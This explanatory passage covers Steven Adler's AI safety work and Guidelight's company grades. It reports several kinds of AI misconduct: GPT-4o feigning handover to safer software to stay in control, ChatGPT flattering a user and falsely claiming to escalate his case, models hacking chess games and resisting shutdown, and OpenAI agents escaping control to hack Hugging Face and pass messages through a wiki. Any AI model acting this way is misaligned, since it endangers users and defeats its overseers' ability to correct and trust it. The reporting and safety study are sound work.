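Adler called his results "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave". He had already told Fortune (2025) that instructing a model not to flatter people might not work. The people or programs grading a model can only penalise the flattery they notice, so training may teach the model to flatter less obviously.

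The episode is embarrassing for OpenAI because the test takes only an hour. Competition could explain skipping a three-month test, but it hardly explains skipping this one. Adler's explanation is that companies sometimes fail to measure even risks they know about and say they care about. Another possibility, less sinister but no more reassuring, is that nobody at OpenAI had the job of running this test.

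In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. The first change directly addresses the thumbs-up problem, but the second could undermine the first, because some users will choose a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models, so Adler's scores describe a 2025 product, and assessing the current one would require running his tests again, at a cost of 20 cents.

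### The shutdown test

A month later, Adler tested whether GPT-4o would keep itself running when this endangered the person relying on it. He described the test in *Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?*, published on 11 June.

Adler had ChatGPT play the role of software responsible for someone's safety. In different scenarios, it monitored a scuba diver, helped a diabetic avoid blood sugar problems, flew a plane on autopilot or worked on strategy to protect soldiers. The model then learned that safer software was available, and it could either let that software take over or pretend to while secretly staying in control. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* quotes Adler's finding that ChatGPT stepped aside in some simulations but only pretended to in others, "even at the cost of the user's safety".

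In Adler's tests, GPT-4o kept control in up to 72 percent of cases, according to iAfrica. The rate varied widely depending on how he framed the situation. He concluded that current models "don't necessarily have your best interests at heart".

In the interview with Frazier, Adler says a model's resistance to being replaced matters because a company can switch the model off only while it is on computers the company controls. If the model copied itself elsewhere, the company could shut down its whole data centre without stopping it. A tendency towards self-preservation would therefore be most dangerous in a system that was also good at hacking, which GPT-4o was not.

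GPT-4o was continuing a story about a fictional diver and fictional safer software, and its training text surely included plenty of stories in which a computer resists being shut down. The choice to pretend doesn't prove that the model had any lasting wish to survive. If anything, the large effect of framing counts against that, since a system with a firm goal of staying on should pursue it however someone describes the situation. The 72 percent is also not an estimate of how likely a real diving computer would be to betray its owner, because Adler picked the situations and offered only two options, one of which was a deception that the model might never have come up with by itself.

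But the test shows that GPT-4o could choose the dangerous option when the prompt offered it, and that nobody should count on it to choose the safe one. A diver is in much the same danger whether the software has a survival instinct or is imitating a character that has one. The effect of framing isn't reassuring either, because a company that builds a product on the model can't foresee every way a situation will be framed.

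Adler knows that tests like these are imperfect. He told Frazier that people who run them are "always squinting a little bit" to judge how well the results carry over to the real world. He prefers to build a realistic version of the thing he fears and then measure it, and he praised an Anthropic experiment that did so. Its researchers used invented documents to give a model a secret goal, then tested whether anyone could discover it. He also likes work by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade had models such as OpenAI's o3 play chess against engines they couldn't beat, and the models sometimes tried to hack the game instead.

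Palisade later found that some models disobeyed commands to shut down, and did so far more often after being told they would "never run again". CleanTechnica (2025) reported that clearer instructions didn't remove the problem. Critics still thought the results were flawed, but Adler said people shouldn't dismiss them.

GPT-4o also lacked deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI uses to train newer models to reason about its safety rules before answering. The 72 percent result is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's later models. By 2026 Adler was writing about less hypothetical events, in essays such as *OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered*.

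### Allan Brooks and the million-word conversation

Adler's third case was that of a real user, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who ran a small business and had no history of mental illness. In 2025, Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT's help. The chatbot also persuaded him that the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger and that its fate depended on him. He held these beliefs for about three weeks before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him let go of them.

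The New York Times had covered the story, but Adler got Brooks's permission to study the full log and published his analysis in October. The log ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks averaged about ten hours a day on the exchanges over roughly a month.

To measure how far ChatGPT had gone along with Brooks, Adler used a set of classifiers, programs that judge whether a message has a particular quality. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them publicly earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90 percent affirmed that he was unique.

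These are percentages of messages in a single conversation, which Adler chose because it had gone badly. They would be easier to interpret alongside scores for ordinary chats, since someone asking for help with a spreadsheet may also get a lot of justified agreement. Classifiers also make mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand, and ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had just one conversation each, OpenAI would get 800,000 false alarms a week.

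Conversations like Brooks's should still be among the easier ones to find, because OpenAI could look for people who talk to ChatGPT for hours every day and receive almost nothing but agreement, instead of having to act on one suspicious message. Adler wrote that anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own safety tools would have seen the warning signs. Landymore cautions that OpenAI may have been using these tools without saying so. If it was, it failed to act on the warning signs, which is hardly better than missing them.

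Adler was most disturbed by an exchange near the end, when Brooks realised that his discoveries were worthless and demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later added that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that people at the company would review the session. None of this was true. ChatGPT had no way to request a human review and couldn't see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything.

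Adler knew all this from his time at OpenAI, but the messages were so insistent that he began to doubt himself. He asked the company whether it had added such a feature, and it confirmed that it had not. A user without his background had little chance of knowing that the messages were false. The false promise may also have done practical harm, because someone who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it.

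Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the "severe psychological impact" on him and including excerpts from his chats with ChatGPT. The replies were mostly generic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Adler found that support had not passed the case to the company's Trust & Safety team, which handles harmful uses of the product.

Most of his remedies are similarly ordinary. He thinks OpenAI should staff its support teams properly, use the safety tools it already has, and nudge people to end very long chats and start new ones. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of pages about a world-changing discovery, the most likely continuation is more of the same. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. A new chat removes most of that context, though ChatGPT's memory may carry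 some of it over. A man who thinks the world depends on him may also well ignore a suggestion to take a break.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since worked with mental health experts to improve the chatbot's responses to people in distress, and that ChatGPT now directed them to professional help and encouraged breaks in long sessions. Landymore, however, wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT less sycophantic and then more sycophantic again.

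*You're Not Crazy*, a clinical report on a woman treated in hospital for delusions associated with ChatGPT use, contains a little evidence about a later model. She went back to the chatbot after her discharge and found its new version, GPT-5, "much harder to manipulate". This is encouraging, but it is one patient's impression, and her medication had changed in the meantime.

Nobody knew how common such episodes were. Nolan cites a count of at least 17 reported cases across all chatbots, at least three of them involving ChatGPT, but it misses everyone who never told a journalist or a doctor. Adler said the "scale and intensity are worse than I would have expected for 2025", although he didn't think the problem was impossible to solve. He had suggested to Frazier that psychiatric hospitals collect data on how often chatbots contribute to their patients' illness.

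Illinois had already banned therapy chatbots without waiting for such data. Frazier thought that as a child he would have preferred a chatbot to the long drive to a therapist. Adler agreed that bans are often inefficient, though sometimes justified. OpenAI had the most evidence of any company.

### The New York Times essay and the missing comparison

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults, on the principle of treating adults like adults. He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could now safely relax its restrictions. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

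Adler did not object to that principle. He had helped to deal with the erotic role-play of 2021, and he worried then, as he does now, about the intense attachment that some troubled users form to a chatbot. In his New York Times essay, he therefore asked OpenAI to prove that it had fixed the mental health problems, arguing that people deserved more than the company's word.

OpenAI had published some numbers the day before the essay appeared. According to Santa Clara University, the company estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

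Deepfake Watch quotes Adler's complaint that OpenAI released the figures "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Altman had claimed an improvement, which a single figure can't show. The reported 0.07 percent would be half the spring rate if that rate had been 0.14 percent, but double it if the rate had been 0.035 percent.

Even a falling rate would be hard to interpret. Some people have psychosis or mania for reasons unconnected with ChatGPT and will show signs of it in their messages, so the 560,000 include people the chatbot has not harmed. The rate could also fall because millions of healthy new users had joined. Judging OpenAI's safeguards would require figures on how ChatGPT responds to people with signs of psychosis or mania, as well as how many there are. OpenAI published figures on how often the responses met its own standards, but Georgetown Law (2025) found the standards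 and the method poorly explained. OpenAI also did not commit to regular updates, and warned that future measurements might not be comparable with these.

In OpenAI's defence, a company that publishes an alarming number invites criticism that its more secretive rivals avoid. If every disclosure leads only to demands for more, companies are safest disclosing nothing. This is a reason to ask all of them for the same figures on the same schedule, and Adler had already used his newsletter to call for more disclosure from the industry.

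OpenAI postponed the launch of "adult mode" in December 2025, and Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, said it would arrive in early 2026, as Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reported. In January the company released a model that estimates a user's age and applies stricter protections to teenagers. This helps keep children out, but the people Adler was most worried about include adults, and an age check can't identify which adults are vulnerable. Critics made much the same point in *ChatGPT's erotica rollout raises concerns over safety and ethics* (Clarke, 2026).

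In March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch again. According to The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026), the company did so to focus on things that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality.

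## Guidelight AI Standards

In 2025, Adler asked governments to require minimum safety practices of every frontier company. On 19 May 2026, he and Page Hedley launched Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that tries to improve those practices without waiting for a law. Hedley is its chief executive and Adler its chief scientist. Hedley had been a policy adviser at OpenAI but left in 2019, the year before Adler arrived.

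Adler and Hedley both told WIRED that their time at OpenAI led them to the idea. Hedley learned there that people inside the company were worried too and "don't have all the answers". Adler said commercial labs are under heavy pressure to deal with safety quickly. He thinks that is often appropriate, but that there are some problems "you just can't handle on a just-in-time basis".

Private donors fund Guidelight, which refuses money from AI companies and their employees. The ban on employee donations matters because employees often own shares in their company, so their interests can be much the same as their employer's. The same reasoning applies to Adler, who discloses that he still holds equity in OpenAI and now helps to grade it and its competitors. Disclosing the shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but readers who know about them can check whether the grades favor OpenAI.

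Joe Kwon, one of Guidelight's researchers, works on both the standards and the assessments, and previously worked on AI governance and on modelling how AI could cause harm, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*.

### How the standards work

Guidelight writes a standard, compares it with what each company has made public, and publishes a grade. It has no power to fine anyone or delay a model, so it relies on other people to use the grades, such as customers choosing between chatbots, investors worried about lawsuits, or engineers with several job offers. Adler and Hedley therefore want assessments that people outside the AI world can easily understand, and standards that companies can reasonably meet.

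Two of the standards cover transparency and capability testing, and both are needed. Suppose a company announces that it tested a new model for biological risks and found nothing alarming. Readers can't tell whether it tested the finished model or an earlier version, what tools the model had, or what result would have alarmed the company. A transparency standard can require the company to publish these details, and it is fairly easy to grade because the company has either published them or it hasn't.

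A company can be open about a bad test. In Adler's crash-test comparison, a car maker that admitted to testing at only 10 miles an hour would deserve a good mark for transparency and a poor one for testing. Testing is also harder to grade than transparency, because experts disagree about how hard testers must try to bring out a dangerous ability.

Conversely, a company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes almost nothing will lose marks for testing as well as transparency, because Guidelight grades on public evidence.

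A third standard, on control, is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm even if their makers have failed to align them.

### The letter to SpaceX's investors

Guidelight's first public action was a letter about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired xAI in February 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly hoping to raise up to $75 billion. The letter, published the day Guidelight launched, warned prospective investors about "unpriced risks" from xAI. Three other nonprofits signed it: Encode AI, The Midas Project, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

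The signatories pointed in particular to Grok bringing up "white genocide" without prompting, and to xAI letting it generate thousands of sexualised images of women and children, which spread widely on Musk's social network, X. After the second incident, at least 37 US attorneys general demanded that xAI protect women and children on its platform. The signatories also said that xAI lagged behind the industry in publishing detailed plans for managing risks such as the use of its models in cyberattacks. They cited a Washington Post report that only "two or three" people at xAI were working on safety as of January.

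Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among frontier developers, and that its incidents and the regulatory attention they drew were "far out of proportion to its market share". The second claim is harder to assess, partly because Grok posts on a public social network, where its mistakes are unusually visible. A chatbot's misbehavior in a private conversation may never make the news. Investors still have reason to care about visible failures, and a demand from 37 attorneys general suggests a real risk of legal costs, whether or not some competitor behaves just as badly in private.

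SpaceX had recently agreed to sell a significant portion of its computing capacity to Anthropic, which made it unclear whether xAI still meant to compete at the frontier. The signatories wanted SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, wanted xAI to publish a safety and governance plan. Adler said investors should ask how much it would cost to manage the risks responsibly, and what might happen if xAI didn't.

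The letter credited xAI with some improvements, including a wider agreement with the White House to allow tests of its models before release. It also acknowledged that AI might increase SpaceX's value. According to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*, the signatories wanted investors to have enough information to "reasonably price" SpaceX's exposure to AI, including both the upside and the risks. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately reply to WIRED's request for comment.

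SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's prospectus omitted information about xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group owned no SpaceX stock. SpaceX's deal with xAI had valued xAI at $250 billion, equivalent to about a seventh of SpaceX's total value when it listed.

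SpaceX went public on 12 June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and closed the day at $2.1 trillion, up about 19 percent. Kantrowitz (2026) thought the price far higher than the company's finances justified, since SpaceX had lost nearly $5 billion the year before after spending heavily on AI infrastructure. Buyers willing to overlook a loss of that size were unlikely to be put off by a missing safety plan. Guidelight counts on investors to press for change, but these investors evidently didn't need the disclosures before they bought. The letter may still have been right about the risks, because investors can ignore a risk that later costs them money.

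Adler's OpenAI shares create a possible conflict of interest here too, because the first company he criticised through Guidelight was a direct competitor of OpenAI that was about to raise an enormous amount of money. But a year earlier, he had asked to be heard in opposition to OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit against it. The incidents are also on the public record, so readers can check them without relying on his account.

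### The pacing letter

Guidelight had more success with the companies' staff. In July 2026, Guidelight and Encode organised an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, according to MINT Lab (2026).

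Many of the companies' senior people had now publicly said something close to what Adler had wanted them to tell governments in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reproduces a comment by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought the main purpose was to let everyone know that the others might be willing to stop too. He expected the "tools" to include treaty design, talks with China and the kind of verification technology Adler had called for in "Contain and verify".

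The letter didn't commit anyone to slowing down, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed it as too little, too late. Some people suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and had let the nonprofits front it so that it would look more grassroots and less like a pact between competitors. Astral Codex Ten, which welcomed the letter and congratulated Adler by name, put the chance of this at about 30 percent but offered no direct evidence. Guidelight and Encode both refuse the companies' money, but Guidelight had just worked on a shared cause with people from companies it was about to grade.

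### The August 2026 grades

In August 2026, Guidelight gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F.

The grades are based on public evidence, so Meta's F doesn't show that the company does nothing to make its models safe. A company that does careful safety work in private can leave the same public record as one that does none, and someone would need to look inside the companies to tell them apart.

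The problem may shrink over time. If customers and investors care about the grades, a company with good practices and a bad grade can improve its grade by publishing what it already does. The companies that stay silent will then increasingly be those with nothing good to report, and outsiders can reasonably think worse of them. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the grades affect somebody's decisions, which the SpaceX listing gives some reason to doubt, and if companies can publish their practices with little effort or risk. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, because publishing them would help an attacker.

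A good grade can also mislead, because a grader who works from public documents can catch a broken promise only when other public evidence exposes it. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety". It found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match how the companies behaved. Adler had found in 2025 that companies often fell short of the testing they had promised.

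Different people produced the two sets of grades about a month apart. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI a failing grade. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth. The two organisations agree closely about Anthropic and OpenAI. They disagree about Google, which Guidelight marks well below OpenAI, and most of all about Meta, which Guidelight places last and the institute places ahead of xAI.

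The comparison gives little reason to suspect that Adler's shares influenced the result. Guidelight's mark for OpenAI is only slightly higher than the institute's, and its mark for xAI, the company it had criticised to investors, is also higher. The gap between their grades for Meta is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use them. The institute and Guidelight judge companies on different lists of practices, so both placings may be fair, but an investor who sees only one grade for each company will get a very different impression of Meta depending on who gave it. Adler had complained in 2025 that AI companies were each inventing their own crash-test dummy, and the organisations that grade those companies now use different tests too.

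### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI later discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that the company was "still really doing full investigation". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised to publish a technical report when the investigation was finished.

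OpenAI said that it had no upcoming release planned for any of the models involved. One was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated, encrypted and made inaccessible to its researchers. Altman said the company had paused training after the incident. OpenAI also said that its review had so far found nothing else as severe or large.

If so, the minimum testing period before public release that Adler proposed in April 2025 would not have prevented the attack, because no release was coming that would have triggered the testing. The incident strongly supports the harder version of his proposal, which would require testing before a company uses a model internally.

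The technical report came out on 26 August, along with reports from independent researchers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also listed things OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. Adler wrote that the investigation left major questions unanswered.

Much of the doubt concerns what the outside investigators could examine. OpenAI had brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July. It also says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

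That assurance covers what OpenAI removed from the report, but not what lay outside the investigation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set the terms of the review. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the period under investigation. This narrow scope limits how much assurance the review can give, just as a financial audit would be limited if it covered only one week of accounts, chosen by the company.

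In September, Fortune reported another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Researchers found signs that OpenAI employees had probably learned of it and shut the agents down, but the company had apparently decided not to disclose it. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement that nothing else was as severe as the Hugging Face attack, since the wiki incident may have been less severe. But so far, OpenAI itself has decided which incidents are serious enough for the public to hear about.

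The METR and Redwood work is still valuable despite its narrow terms. Three people with access to OpenAI's offices could learn things that Adler couldn't from public documents, and they published their findings within about seven weeks of the attack. A review of every related incident would have taken much longer. But a company can also refuse access next time, which gives evaluators a reason to accept terms they dislike.

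### Who should write the standards

Adler's former manager, Miles Brundage, is trying to solve the access problem more directly. In January 2026 he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which argues that outside auditors should examine frontier models and that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework" (Fortune, 2026). AVERI is also working on standards for such audits. An auditor with full access could tell whether a poorly graded company was careless or just secretive, which Guidelight can't do. But until a law or a large customer requires audits, companies can refuse them, whereas Guidelight can grade a company without its cooperation.

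The companies are also writing standards themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others backed the new Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that connect broad international standards with practical assessments of AI systems, according to its host, the Linux Foundation (2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents this as a way to help societies evaluate and govern increasingly capable systems. The Linux Foundation did not name Anthropic as a member at the launch, but Anthropic has been planning a separate standards body with OpenAI and Google since September.

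Such a body would have advantages over Guidelight. Its members know what happens inside their own labs, can discuss some security problems they couldn't safely publish, and are more likely to follow rules they helped write. All three could also agree to test for longer, which could ease the race between them.

The danger is that companies will write standards they already meet. A slow or expensive practice would need the support of the same companies that would have to follow it, and they could call whatever they agreed on the industry standard. Even without access, an outside grader can help by comparing the companies' standard with its own and pointing out what is missing.

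Membership is also a problem. The three companies planning the body received Guidelight's three highest grades in August, while xAI and Meta received the lowest and are not among the planners. A voluntary body can't make those two follow, and Adler raised the same objection to a "race to the top".
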